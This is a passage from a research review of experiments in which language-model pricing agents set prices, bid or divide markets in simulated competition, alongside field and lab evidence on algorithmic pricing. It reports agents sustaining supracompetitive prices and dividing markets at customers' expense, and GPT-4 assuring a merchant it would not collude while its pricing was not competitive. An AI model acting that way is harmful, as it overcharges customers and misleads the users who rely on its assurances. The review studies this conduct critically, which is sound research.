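Under the profit wording, *b* was 0.103, so when the rival's last price was 0.10 lower, the agent's next price tended to be about 0.01 lower. Under the undercutting wording, *b* was 0.022. The coefficient on the agent's own last price was 0.484 under the profit wording and 0.280 under the undercutting wording, so price changes faded gradually over several periods. Fish and colleagues conclude that the agents' behavior is consistent with a reward-punishment scheme, and that the scheme is steeper under the profit wording. Given their reported standard errors, the difference between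 the two values of *b* falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level.

A positive *b* is weak evidence of punishment, because competing firms also follow each other's prices. In this market, the most profitable reply to a price of 1.925 is about 1.66, and the most profitable reply to 1.473 is 1.473. A firm that considered only its current profit and expected its rival to repeat its last price would therefore cut its price by about 0.4 for each unit its rival's price fell. That is four times the response of the agents with the profit wording.

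Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, found the same problem when they ran the setup of Fish and colleagues with gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, and instructed it to care only about the current period. An agent like this has no reason to punish anyone, yet its coefficient on the rival's last price was 0.21.

The regression also describes only normal play, and Fish and colleagues did not force any price cuts in their GPT-4 markets. Tran and Yu did this with newer models. They copied a running market, forced one firm in the copy to cut its price by 10 percent, and compared the rival's next price in the two versions. When both firms used GPT-5.2, the rival matched the full cut, whereas a firm maximizing its current profit would have matched only about 37 percent of it. But only two of the eight GPT-5.2 markets had reached cartel-like prices. With gpt-oss-20b, the rival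 matched no more of the cut than a firm maximizing current profit would.

Tran and Yu also compared what agents wrote with what they did. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its responses. The open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did so in up to 16 percent of theirs, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated.

These findings are compatible with the implantation results. An agent may avoid cutting its price because its notes warn of a price war, even though neither it nor its rival would start one. Two such agents could keep prices high this way, which Calvano and colleagues would call spurious collusion. Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4, so it is unknown whether the GPT-4 agents kept prices high for this reason.

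Fish and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" in the broad sense, so their main claim doesn't depend on the answer. Their evidence for the claim is strong in this market, but they concede that the market is simple and that they studied only one run length.

### Asking for profit sooner

If agents keep prices high to protect future profits, telling them to care less about the future should lower prices. At Joseph Harrington's suggestion, Fish and colleagues revised the undercutting wording, telling agents to seek profit over many periods but always to prefer earlier profit to later profit. In 12 runs, the average price was 1.685, almost the same as the 1.689 under the original wording, and average profit also hardly changed.

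Fish and colleagues consider this further evidence that the high prices are robust. They also found that plans written under the new wording were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. They speculate that mentioning the future, even to make it less important, led the model to write about it more.

However, the new instruction was mild. Even firms patient enough to collude prefer earlier profit, so an agent that fully understood the instruction could have left its price unchanged.

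Keppo and colleagues found that a blunter instruction did change prices. They told agents running on DeepSeek-R1, an open-source reasoning model, to maximize profit over longer or shorter horizons. Two patient agents ended up charging about 22 percent more than the competitive price, while two short-sighted ones charged roughly the competitive price. Strict collusion would produce this difference, but a model might also behave this way because it had learned from its training text that short-sighted firms compete harder, without working out whether a price cut would be profitable.

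### Bidding in an auction

Fish and colleagues also had GPT-4 agents bid against each other in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid. Both bidders valued the item at the same amount, *v*. Competition should push both bids up to about *v* and leave no profit. If both bid almost nothing and each won half the time, each would earn nearly 0.5*v* per auction on average.

One version of the auction instructions reminded the agents that lower winning bids mean higher profits, and the other that higher bids win more often. With the first, agents often bid well below the item's value and earned 0.115*v* on average over 12 runs, about a quarter of what perfect collusion would give them. With the second, bidding was almost fully competitive, with bids close to the full value and average earnings of only 0.006*v*. In the pricing market, by contrast, both wordings had led to supracompetitive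 profits.

### Asking the model whether it would collude

In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 through ChatGPT, as a merchant might, whether using it to help set prices would lead them to collude or form a cartel with other sellers. GPT-4 said it would not, and added that setting prices in collaboration with competitors is illegal and unethical in many jurisdictions.

The paper prints this single conversation as an illustration. The answer is about arrangements with competitors, and the agents in the experiment made none, so it could be accurate even if the model's prices were not competitive. Fish and colleagues worry that several merchants could each get this assurance, use the model in good faith and end up overcharging their customers. They connect the mismatch between the model's assurance and its pricing to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they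 want to hear.

### Agents that divide the market

Firms can also avoid competition by staying out of each other's markets. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, tested this with two firms that could each make products A and B. The firms chose quantities, and the price of each product was 100 minus half its total output. In the main setting, the first firm's unit costs were 40 for A and 50 for B, and the second firm's were the reverse.

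Lin and colleagues used six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and always paired a model with itself. Each market ran for 50 rounds, though the agents didn't know the number. The agents saw the previous 15 rounds and kept plans and insights files like those in the experiment by Fish and colleagues.

They measured division with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the firms' squared market shares. With two firms, it is 0.5 when they split a market equally and 1 when one firm has all of it. They measured harm to customers by the ratio of consumer surplus to its level in the one-shot equilibrium. The table, calculated from the formulas for this market, compares that equilibrium with a perfect division in which each firm makes only its cheaper product and charges the monopoly price.

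| | One-shot equilibrium | Perfect division |
|---|---|---|
| Price of each product | 63.3 | 70 |
| Total output of each product | 73.3 | 60 |
| Herfindahl–Hirschman index | 0.54 | 1 |
| Profit per firm | 1,444 | 1,800 |
| Consumer surplus ratio | 1 | 0.67 |

In a GPT-4.1 run that Lin and colleagues present as representative, the index was 1.0 for both products and the consumer surplus ratio was about 0.73, close to perfect division. By the same formulas, customers lose about 889 per round under perfect division, while the firms gain 711. The net loss is only 178, partly because each product now comes entirely from the firm that makes it more cheaply.

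Under perfect division, either firm could earn about 200 more in a round by making 20 units of the product it had given up, but Lin and colleagues report that agents never returned to a market they had left. They conclude that the agents seemed to understand that returning would provoke retaliation. One GPT-4.1 agent's notes included a plan to watch for the competitor's return or for "sudden retaliation".

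A simpler explanation is that the agents followed their instructions, which included a hint that making very little of a product, "or even none", might be justified, especially when its cost is high. An agent that followed this hint would give up its more expensive product without considering retaliation. The firms also divided the market when their costs were 49 and 50, so a large cost difference wasn't necessary, but the hint was still in the instructions.

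Other parts of the instructions favored returning. They said that agents could reach the long-run goal by maximizing profit in each round, and strongly suggested trying changes of 15 to 20 units, about the size of the profitable return. Agents that stayed out anyway might have feared retaliation or considered the matter settled once they had left. Lin and colleagues did not test how a firm would respond if its rival were forced to return. In notes they print, however, a Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent gives its competitor's production cut as a reason to consider returning to a market it had left. That agent seems to have been responding to an opportunity for profit, which fits poorly with the idea that agents stayed away out of fear.

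Many of the six models divided the markets, but only a few also limited production enough to harm customers. Dividing markets doesn't have to harm customers, because a firm that has a product to itself can still make a lot of it and sell it cheaply.

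## Do the high prices survive when the models, firms and markets differ?

Most early experiments pair an agent with a copy of itself and give both firms the same costs and equally good products. Real competitors are unlikely to be this similar. They may buy software from different vendors, write different instructions, see different data and face demand that changes from day to day. When researchers drop these assumptions one at a time, prices usually stay above the competitive level, though sometimes far below the prices that identical agents would set. Experiments with different agents also show which firm collects the extra profit.

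### Random demand, unequal products and more sellers

In one variation of the market, Fish and colleagues changed the appeal of the outside good at random each period and warned their GPT-4 agents that the same price might earn different profits on different days. Prices stayed above the competitive level in 21 runs with each wording, and the profit wording again led to higher prices than the undercutting wording. The test was mild, since by the demand formula the shocks move a firm's sales by only about 1 percent at the competitive price and 5 or 6 percent at the monopoly price. The agents also still saw each other's exact prices, so they had no reason to mistake a bad day for a rival's price cut.

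In another test, one firm's product had a quality of 2.75 instead of 2. Over 12 runs with each wording, both firms charged more than their competitive prices, and the firm with the better product charged and earned more than the other.

Keppo and colleagues varied the number of sellers. Their agents, all instructed to value future profits, ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They did ten runs for each number of sellers. A run ended when all prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods.

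Keppo and colleagues compare every result with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. But as the number of sellers grows, the competitive price falls and the monopoly price rises, so the last three columns below use benchmarks calculated from the demand formula for each number of sellers.

| Sellers | Final price | Reported rise over 1.47 | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price index |
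|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 1.93 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 (lowest seller) | 3% | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.26 |

Three sellers ended at the full monopoly price, but that price is a round number that agents might settle on for other reasons. With five sellers, prices never converged, and Keppo and colleagues say collusion failed to emerge. Yet even the cheapest of the five charged about 15 percent more than the competitive price for a market of that size. Adding sellers reduced the high prices here, but by less than the reported percentages suggest.

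High prices can also survive in a market where charging more than a rival loses far more customers. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) had two agents sell identical products, so that the cheaper firm won every customer. Agents set up much like those of Fish and colleagues still kept prices high in five runs of 300 periods, leaving customers with only 15 percent of the total surplus. Adding sellers did not reliably lower prices. In one run with three such agents, they kept raising and undercutting a high price, and in one run with four, they settled at the highest price allowed.

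Researchers have also begun to study other kinds of market. Lee cites work by Agrawal and colleagues (2025) on collusion among language-model agents in double auctions, where both buyers and sellers submit offers.

### Two wordings in one market

If high prices depend on both firms using the same instructions, a firm might do better by choosing different ones. Fish and colleagues tested this in 21 runs by giving one GPT-4 agent the profit wording and its rival the undercutting wording. Both firms charged and earned more than they would under competition. The agent with the profit wording charged more than its rival, though less than when both agents had the profit wording. The agent with the undercutting wording earned more than its rival.

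This suggests that an agent inclined toward high prices is vulnerable to a cheaper rival. It does not yet show that a firm should switch to the undercutting wording, because earning more than a rival is different from earning more than before. An invented example with plausible prices makes the difference clear. Suppose two agents with the profit wording both charge 1.80, two with the undercutting wording both charge 1.69, and in a mixed market the first kind charges 1.72 and the second 1.65. The demand formula gives these profits per period for the firm choosing its wording:

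| Own wording | Rival has profit wording | Rival has undercutting wording |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 0.327 | 0.272 |
| Undercutting | 0.325 | 0.301 |

In the mixed market, the undercutting firm earns 0.325 and its rival 0.272. But the undercutting firm would have earned slightly more with the profit wording, because both prices would have been higher. If the mixed-market prices were 1.76 and 1.66, the undercutting firm would earn 0.342, which is more than it would earn with the profit wording. Whether two firms with the profit wording would both keep it therefore depends on small differences in price.

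The result in the other column is more robust. A firm whose rival already undercuts does better by undercutting too, so in this example neither firm would want to be the only one with the high-price agent. Even if competition between the two wordings led both firms to the undercutting one, they would still charge about 1.69, as the GPT-4 agents with that wording did, which is above 1.473.

### Impatient rivals and hidden prices

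In the two-firm market, Keppo and colleagues also paired an agent that valued future profits with one instructed to care only about the current period. The average price was 1.62, compared with 1.80 for two patient agents and 1.47 for two short-sighted ones. The researchers conclude that differences in patience disrupt coordination. However, 1.62 is close to the midpoint of the other two prices, so the price may have fallen only because one agent was short-sighted, with no additional effect from the mismatch.

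In another condition, both agents were patient but only one could see its rival's past prices. The average price fell to 1.58. Keppo and colleagues explain this with a model in which a firm punishes a price cut only if it notices the cut, which happens with probability ρ. If *g* is the one-period gain from cutting and *L* is the profit lost in each later period once punishment begins, cutting does not pay as long as

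δ ≥ g / (g + ρL)

When the rival always notices a price cut (ρ = 1), this is the grim-trigger condition, with a threshold discount factor of 0.39 in the standard market. A rival that is less likely to notice raises the threshold, which is the direction Keppo and colleagues predicted. But their agents had a discount factor of 0.95, and at that value, with the standard market's figures (*g* = 0.074 and *L* = 0.115), a detection chance of just over 3 percent would be enough to deter a cut.

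An agent that can't see its rival's price should notice large cuts far more often than that. If both firms charge 1.80 and one drops to 1.60, the other loses a third of its sales, and demand in this market has no random element that could explain the loss. So prices probably didn't fall because cuts were hard to detect.

Bichler and colleagues offer the better explanation that the data in the prompt affect whether the model considers its rival at all. They began with agents that saw the full price history, including the rival's prices, and changed one feature at a time in the two-firm logit market, with five runs for each change. Agents still priced at the monopoly level when they had to choose from a fixed list of prices, or state probabilities for several prices instead of naming one. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the price index, and so did replacing the full history with a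 summary. When the researchers combined all these changes and consulted the model only once every 50 periods, the index was 0.13.

The agents' notes changed along with their prices. When agents saw full histories and the rival's prices, 96 to 99 percent of their notes contained language about the rival, such as plans to avoid a price war or to hold a high price for the rival to follow. When agents saw summaries instead and the rival's prices were hidden, only 3 to 6 percent did. Notes are an unreliable guide to why a model chose a price, but here they fit the behavior. Both agents had the same limited view in the runs with hidden prices, so prices can fall even when the firms don't differ.

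Prices can stay high even when an agent cannot see its rival's prices. In the market for identical products, Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that saw everything with one that received summaries and stated probabilities, both running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. When both agents could see their rival's prices, the market price averaged 0.356 over the last 100 periods, just below the ceiling of 0.36. When prices were hidden from the second agent, the average was 0.26, still about twice the top of the competitive range. The first agent kept returning to a high price, and the second learned from its own sales that it could charge nearly as much. Each setting was run only once, so the results don't show how often this happens.

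### Facing a different kind of algorithm

Keppo and colleagues also paired their DeepSeek agent with a Q-learning agent, which learns by trial and error and had already trained against another Q-learner. They did ten runs with the Q-table frozen and ten in which it kept updating, and prices did not converge within 1,000 periods in any of them. The lower of the two final prices averaged 1.51 with a frozen table and 1.58 with an updating one.

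Keppo and colleagues attribute this to incompatible signals, since the language model signals cooperation through steady prices, which the Q-learner can't interpret. But trained Q-learners usually fail to keep prices high even with another Q-learner if the two didn't train together. A thousand periods is also very short for an algorithm that typically needs hundreds of thousands. The experiment shows that a ready-trained Q-learner and a language model don't coordinate quickly, but not whether they would after training together.

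A firm deciding whether to buy a language-model agent may care more about how much the agent would earn against the software its rivals already use. Bichler and colleagues tested their summary-based agent, consulted every 25 periods, against four standard learning algorithms in the market for identical products. In ten runs of 2,000 periods against each algorithm, it earned 71 to 72 percent of the two firms' combined profit. It did so by quickly finding profitable prices below those of the standard algorithms, which were still experimenting with high prices.

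The advantage depends on a slow opponent. One algorithm used its rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned. Against a language-model agent that charged high prices, it priced just below the agent and earned 71 percent of the profit. After about 200 periods, the language-model agent stopped charging its high price.

So a firm may have good reason to adopt a language-model agent even if the agent competes hard at first. The effect on customers could then change as more firms adopt one. Both summary-based agents and agents with full price histories can be attractive to the firms that buy them. In the experiments with identical products, two summary-based agents drove prices down to the competitive range, leaving customers with 95 percent of the surplus, while two with full price histories kept prices high.

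### Models from different vendors

Lee ran the largest test of mixed models, using the four-firm logit market with a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The test used the cheapest current model from each of four vendors: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model, with reasoning off or at its minimum. Lee tested 11 combinations, each in 20 runs of 200 periods. All agents received a shortened form of the profit wording.

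| Models in the market | Average price | Profit gain | Runs with stable prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 of 20 |
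| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 of 20 |

Across all combinations, the profit gain averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding Gemini to a market of Claude or DeepSeek agents raised the firms' profits above the average of the two single-model markets, but none of the effects of two-model mixtures remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only the market with one agent of each model was clearly less profitable than the single-model average, and even that result depends on which correction Lee uses.

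The first few prices explain much of the pattern. Every Gemini agent in every run opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, both well above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which these two models almost stopped changing them, so final prices depended heavily on opening prices. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices settled at 3.00, their opening level. Each firm in those runs earned less than half its competitive profit, while the agents' notes described a stable cooperative equilibrium.

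These agents defended their high prices only weakly. After the first 30 periods, when a rival newly undercut a Gemini agent, the agent lowered its own price in the next period only 22 percent of the time. Claude agents did so only 18 percent of the time. Many of those undercuts were probably a cent or two, so a large cut might have provoked a stronger response. But in normal play, prices stayed high largely because the agents had stopped changing them, which fits the broad definition of algorithmic collusion better than the strict one.

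The firm that kept the price up was rarely the one that profited most. In Lee's two-model markets, DeepSeek agents earned more than Claude agents, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, the Gemini agents charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek agents 1.79. Those six cents were worth more than a quarter of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit. In each of Bichler and colleagues' four two-firm markets with unlike Gemini agents, the agent that undercut its rival more often took between 66 and 86 percent of the profit in the last 100 periods. The slightly cheaper firm's advantage follows directly from how demand works, but it is surprising that the more expensive firm accepted lower profits for so long.

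Mixing vendors may matter less when firms divide up products. Lee reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a two-product market like that of Lin and colleagues. Pairs from different vendors colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

### Do more capable models charge more?

Only GPT-4 passed Fish and colleagues' single-seller test. Anthropic's Claude Instant failed even though it settled on a steady price in all three of its runs, and GPT-3.5 settled on one in only one of three. When models this weak set a high price in a two-firm market, it could be a mistake rather than a sign of collusion.

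Above that level, the evidence shows no clear trend. Fish and colleagues repeated their two-firm experiment with GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting, using the profit wording in 21 runs. The average price was 1.79 (a price index of about 0.70), and the median was 1.72. Average profit was 43 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. GPT-4 with the same wording had come close to monopoly profits.

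The runs behind those averages varied a lot. If both firms had charged 1.79 in every run, the profit gain would have been about 0.89 instead of 0.43. The mean price was above the median price, while the mean profit was below the median profit, which suggests that a few runs ended with prices so high that they drove customers away. Tran and Yu's GPT-5.2 markets also varied.

The difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 can't be attributed to capability alone. Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4 its goal in the same message as the market data, but they put GPT-5.2's goal in a separate system prompt, which models typically treat as standing instructions. GPT-5.2 also reasoned at length before answering. They tested GPT-5.2 with only one wording, so the experiment doesn't show whether a newer model is as sensitive to wording as GPT-4 was.

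Keppo and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of capability by pairing their 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter version from the same family. The average price was 1.78, almost the same as the 1.80 for two large models, although prices took more than twice as long to settle. They describe the larger model as the leader, but in their example run it ended up charging slightly less than its smaller rival, about 1.75 against 1.80, which would earn it roughly 15 percent more. They did not run two small models against each other, so the effect of size on price remains uncertain.

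They also repeated their main tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which they consider more capable than the DeepSeek model, in five runs per condition. Two patient agents charged 2.31, far above the monopoly price. Two short-sighted agents charged 1.05, barely above cost and far below the competitive price. Neither pair maximized profit well. Pairing a patient agent with a short-sighted one led to a price of 2.00. Compared with two patient agents, this raised the profit gain from about 0.14 to 0.96, by the market's formulas. Customers benefited from the lower price, and the firms also earned more because the two patient agents had been overpricing.

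The DeepSeek model and GPT-5-mini differ in vendor as well as capability, and Lee's results show how much the vendor can matter. Four models from the same price tier, given the same instructions and using little or no reasoning, had profit gains ranging from 0.79 to below zero. Fish and colleagues report that their follow-up, *EconEvals* (2025), also found supracompetitive pricing to varying degrees in several models, including Claude and Gemini models.

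Bichler and colleagues varied reasoning effort within a single model, the more recent GPT-5.6 Terra from OpenAI, in the market for identical products. In both runs, one agent saw the full history and the other a summary, and both saw the rival's prices. Without reasoning, both agents charged the 0.36 ceiling almost throughout and split the profit equally. With medium reasoning, the average market price in the last 100 periods was 0.34, and one agent took 96 percent of the profit. But each setting had only one run, and turning on reasoning also changed the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

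High prices have persisted with better models, but there is no good evidence that better models charge more than weaker ones. A convincing test would give identical instructions to several generations of one vendor's models, vary reasoning effort separately, and report profits as well as prices. Profits matter because many of the highest prices in these studies were mistakes that cost the firms money. A model that was better at making profit might therefore charge less than a weaker one and still charge the full monopoly price.

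## Is there evidence from real markets and from people?

Researchers who simulate a market know its competitive price because they wrote the demand formula. They can also inspect the agents' tables and force an agent to cut its price. With a real shop, they usually see only prices and perhaps costs. Simulations show what an algorithm can learn in a market built for it, but not which algorithms firms use or how those algorithms affect real customers.

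Firms do not typically disclose whether they use AI to set prices (Adams, Liu and Miller, 2026, *Who Uses AI for Pricing?*). *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, by Tobias Werner, collects some of the available evidence. Researchers at Alibaba have described a pricing system that uses a form of Q-learning, and a Chinese budget hotel group uses reinforcement learning to set discounts. In a survey of companies that sell repricing software, 27 percent said their tools were self-learning, while 44 percent used simpler methods such as fixed rules. These figures are self-reported, and the companies have a commercial incentive to describe their tools as self-learning.

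A real shop may also charge more because its costs or demand rose, because it has few rivals, or because it now knows better what customers will pay. Field researchers therefore look for comparisons where collusion would produce a different result from these other causes.

### Petrol stations in Germany

In the best-known comparison, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but the researchers did not know which stations had adopted it. They therefore looked for structural breaks, dates on which a station's pricing behavior changed abruptly in ways that suggest software, such as a sudden increase in the number of price changes. Most of the breaks occurred around the time the software became widely available.

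Stations choose whether to adopt pricing software, and a station that expects its margins to rise may be more willing to pay for it. A simple comparison would then attribute to the software an increase that would have happened anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption at headquarters as an instrument, meaning something that makes a station more likely to adopt but should not otherwise affect its margins. The method fails if headquarters changed other things at the same time, such as the profit it expected from each station.

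In the January 2021 version of their study, Assad and colleagues reported that adopting pricing algorithms raised margins only at stations that had competitors. In an early working paper, they found that in markets with two stations, margins did not change when one station adopted and rose 28 percent when both did. Later revisions may have changed that figure, which refers to margins rather than pump prices. If a station made 8 cents on a liter sold for 1.40 euros, a 28 percent higher margin would add about 2 cents to the price.

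The contrast between one adopter and two is more informative than the size of the effect. Margins did not rise for stations with no competitors or for lone adopters, as they should have if the software merely predicted demand better. Having two programs compete with each other seems to matter, and Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, concluded that adoption may have softened competition.

But the researchers did not observe the software itself. The programs may have learned to collude, or both stations may have bought from the same supplier, whose software then coordinated their prices. Clark and Ershov (2023) discuss this second possibility, collusion among adopters of the same product, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Harrington (2024) proposes a similar pattern as a test for whether firms agreed to adopt the software. In his model, adopters' average price rises with the number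 of adopters if the firms coordinated their decisions to adopt, but does not depend on that number if they decided independently. So a pattern that looks like learned collusion might instead reflect an understanding among people. Werner adds that the neural-network programs reported in petrol retailing work from existing data sets, whereas the agents in the simulations learn by trying out prices against each other.

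### Online sellers that undercut and then reset

Musolff's study of online marketplaces, *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, compared prices before and after sellers began using repricing software and found that the software initially made prices fall. The adopters' own prices dropped by 16.93 percent and market prices by 9.67 percent.

Software companies responded by offering "resetting" strategies. Suppose two sellers use programs that each undercut the other by a cent, and the price of a kettle has fallen from $30 to $22. One program then resets its price to $30. The other charges $29.99, and the price starts falling again. Both sellers now charge more on average than if they had stayed at $22, although neither program has learned anything.

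When a seller adopted resetting in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4 percent. Musolff's model, in which sellers choose a pricing rule and let it set their prices, suggests that the average price over a cycle will be the monopoly price.

The price cuts produced by real pricing algorithms may well last where no seller resets its price to a higher level. Fisher (2025), in an advocacy article on antitrust, argues that these cuts are short-lived. The two estimates for market prices do not establish this, because they describe different events and not every market goes through both. A fall of 9.67 percent followed by a rise of 11.4 percent would leave a price 0.6 percent above where it began, but price cycles were still relatively rare in Musolff's data, even among products with at least one seller using a repricing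 tool.

The resetting rules are relevant to tacit collusion because people designed them to get rivals to raise their prices. That human design also makes them poor evidence of *algorithmic* collusion as the simulation studies use the term.

### Fast rules that need no learning

A pricing rule can raise prices even if nobody designed it to influence rivals. Economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay have studied pricing algorithms as commitment devices. A firm whose software reacts to every price change has in effect committed to a response, which its rivals can take into account.

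The standard two-firm market illustrates the idea, though it is not Brown and MacKay's own model. Firm 2 runs a program that immediately sets its most profitable price given firm 1's current price. Firm 1 changes its price only once a week. If firm 1 charges 1.473, firm 2 does too. If firm 1 charges more, firm 2 also raises its price, but by less, so firm 1 loses fewer customers than it would if firm 2's price stayed the same.

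By the market's formulas, firm 1 earns the most by charging about 1.64, and firm 2 responds with about 1.55. Firm 1 then earns 0.237 per period and firm 2 earns 0.295, compared with 0.223 each at the competitive price. Consumer surplus falls from 0.715 to 0.608. Firm 2's program maximizes only current profit and has no rule for punishing a rival. If its owner set it to match firm 1's price instead, firm 1 would control both prices and would choose 1.925, the monopoly price.

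*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues in its discussion of policy that a single firm with a superior pricing algorithm can cause higher prices without collusion, in markets that would otherwise count as competitive.

In this illustration, one fast firm is enough to raise prices. The German study found no increase with only one adopter, so simple fast following does not explain its results well. Resetting might fit better, because a reset works only if the rival soon raises its price too, and a rival with software is more likely to do so. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the German programs did anything like this.

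### Firms that hire people for AI pricing

Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The rise of AI pricing*, searched online job advertisements from across the whole American economy from 2010 to early 2024. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised at least one job that required AI skills and mentioned "pricing". The share of pricing jobs that required AI skills rose from 0.12 percent in 2010 to 1.34 percent in early 2024. Avaradi, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing and Monetary Policy*, put this share at 3 percent in 2025.

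Adams and colleagues then matched the advertisements to the accounts of publicly traded firms and compared how the firms changed between 2010 and 2023. A firm whose AI share of pricing jobs rose by one percentage point more than another's had about 1.1 percent more sales growth and about 0.26 percent more growth in its markup, measured as sales divided by the cost of goods sold. The markup result came mainly from medium-sized firms and was statistically indistinguishable from zero for the smallest and largest thirds.

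Job advertisements are an indirect measure of adoption. A firm may advertise a job and never fill it, or it may adopt without advertising by giving the work to existing staff or buying software from a supplier. Uber, which Adams and colleagues used to check their method, began automating its surge pricing around 2012 but shows up as an adopter only in 2013. Firms with higher markups in 2010 were also somewhat more likely to adopt later. Looking at changes over time removes fixed differences between firms, but a firm that modernized its pricing probably modernized other things too.

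These findings may have nothing to do with collusion. Adams and colleagues explain them with a model of a monopolist that uses AI to learn about its customers, and the monopolist has no rivals to collude with.

That kind of learning supports two practices that people often confuse with collusion. In *dynamic pricing*, a firm changes its price as conditions change, like Uber when many people want a ride at once. In *personalized pricing*, it charges customers different amounts according to what it knows about them. Adams and colleagues, in their bulletin for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, link adopters' growth and profits to this kind of price discrimination. Either practice can cost some customers more, but a firm with no competitors can use both, whereas collusion depends on how firms respond to each other. Software can do all three at once. Margins did not rise at German stations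 without competitors, which is useful evidence that something other than better knowledge of customers helped raise them at stations with competitors.

### Language models, and what no field study has found

Much less is known about language models that set prices in commerce. The German software spread in 2017, years before GPT-4, and none of these field studies identifies a language model as the program setting a price. Adams and colleagues count a job advertisement as AI pricing if it mentions pricing and any one of more than thirty AI skills, from image recognition to chatbots, so a rise in these jobs doesn't show how many firms let a language model choose a price. Firms also seldom disclose their methods, so a lack of reports isn't evidence that they don't use language models this way.

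None of the field studies described here has identified autonomous collusion by learning agents. The petrol study comes closest, because margins rose only where both competitors had adopted pricing programs. To establish such collusion, researchers would need access to the programs or their records. They would have to show that the programs learned their behavior from the market, that nobody had coordinated their adoption or written the high prices into their rules, and that the programs would have responded to a price cut in a way that made it unprofitable. The lack of evidence does not mean such collusion is rare, because these studies could hardly have recognized it.

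### People and algorithms in the same market

Laboratory experiments can't show what deployed software does, but they can measure the prices people set. Those prices are a more realistic benchmark for algorithms than the competitive price, because people also collude tacitly. If two managers would have charged high prices anyway, an algorithm that does the same has changed little for customers.

Werner tested this with 313 participants and the same kind of Q-learning agents as in the simulations. Sixty simulated customers each bought one unit from the cheapest seller if the price was no more than 4. Sellers had no costs and chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. Werner used 1 as the competitive price, and the monopoly price was 4. Participants played three games of 25, 17 and 11 rounds, with new opponents for each game. In mixed markets, they faced a trained algorithm that no longer learned.

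| Sellers | Average market price, two firms | Average market price, three firms |
|---|---|---|
| People only, first game | 2.14 | 1.57 |
| People only, third game | 2.84 | 2.40 |
| People only, all games | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| One algorithm, otherwise people | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| Two algorithms and one person | – | 2.48 |
| Algorithms only | 3.97 | 2.26 |

Two algorithms charged almost the monopoly price, well above what two people charged, even with practice. With three sellers, algorithms charged more than people at first, but the difference had disappeared by the third game. Replacing one of two people with an algorithm made no significant difference to the price, which is broadly what Assad and colleagues found for petrol margins. With three sellers, a single algorithm seems to have lowered prices, though the evidence is weaker (p = 0.07).

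The algorithm played win-stay, lose-shift, switching between prices of 4 and 1. Some participants worked out that they could undercut it at 3, take all the customers and earn 180, then match its price of 1 for a round so that it would go back to 4. Against one algorithm, this cycle averages 105 per round, less than the 120 from steady cooperation. Against two algorithms, it averages 100, compared with 80 for cooperating. Werner estimates that 29 percent of participants played this way in both kinds of market, even though it earned more than cooperating only against two algorithms.

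The comparison favors the algorithms in one respect. Werner chose the algorithm that played against people for its performance, and used the same learning settings in the all-algorithm markets. Across the full range of settings, 53 percent of three-firm simulations ended with the algorithms charging the competitive price. At the chosen two-firm settings, an algorithm would still pick more than a third of its prices at random after 100 million periods, while the participants had 53 rounds to learn the game.

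### Would people let the algorithm decide?

Werner decided who used an algorithm, but in a real market someone has to choose to use one and keep using it. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) gave participants that choice in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, using Werner's two-firm market and algorithm. They assigned 100 people to each of three conditions. The first group set its own prices. The second could hand over all its pricing to the algorithm at the start of each of five games. The third could take the algorithm's recommendations and override them in any round.

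Between 45 and 86 percent of participants adopted the algorithm, depending on the condition and the game. More adopted it when they could override it, but adoption fell over time in both conditions. In the first game, the average price was about 3.2 for pairs who could delegate their pricing, compared with 2.5 for pairs without an algorithm. By the fifth game, pairs without an algorithm charged about 3.1, compared with 2.7 for those who could delegate and 2.2 for those who could get recommendations.

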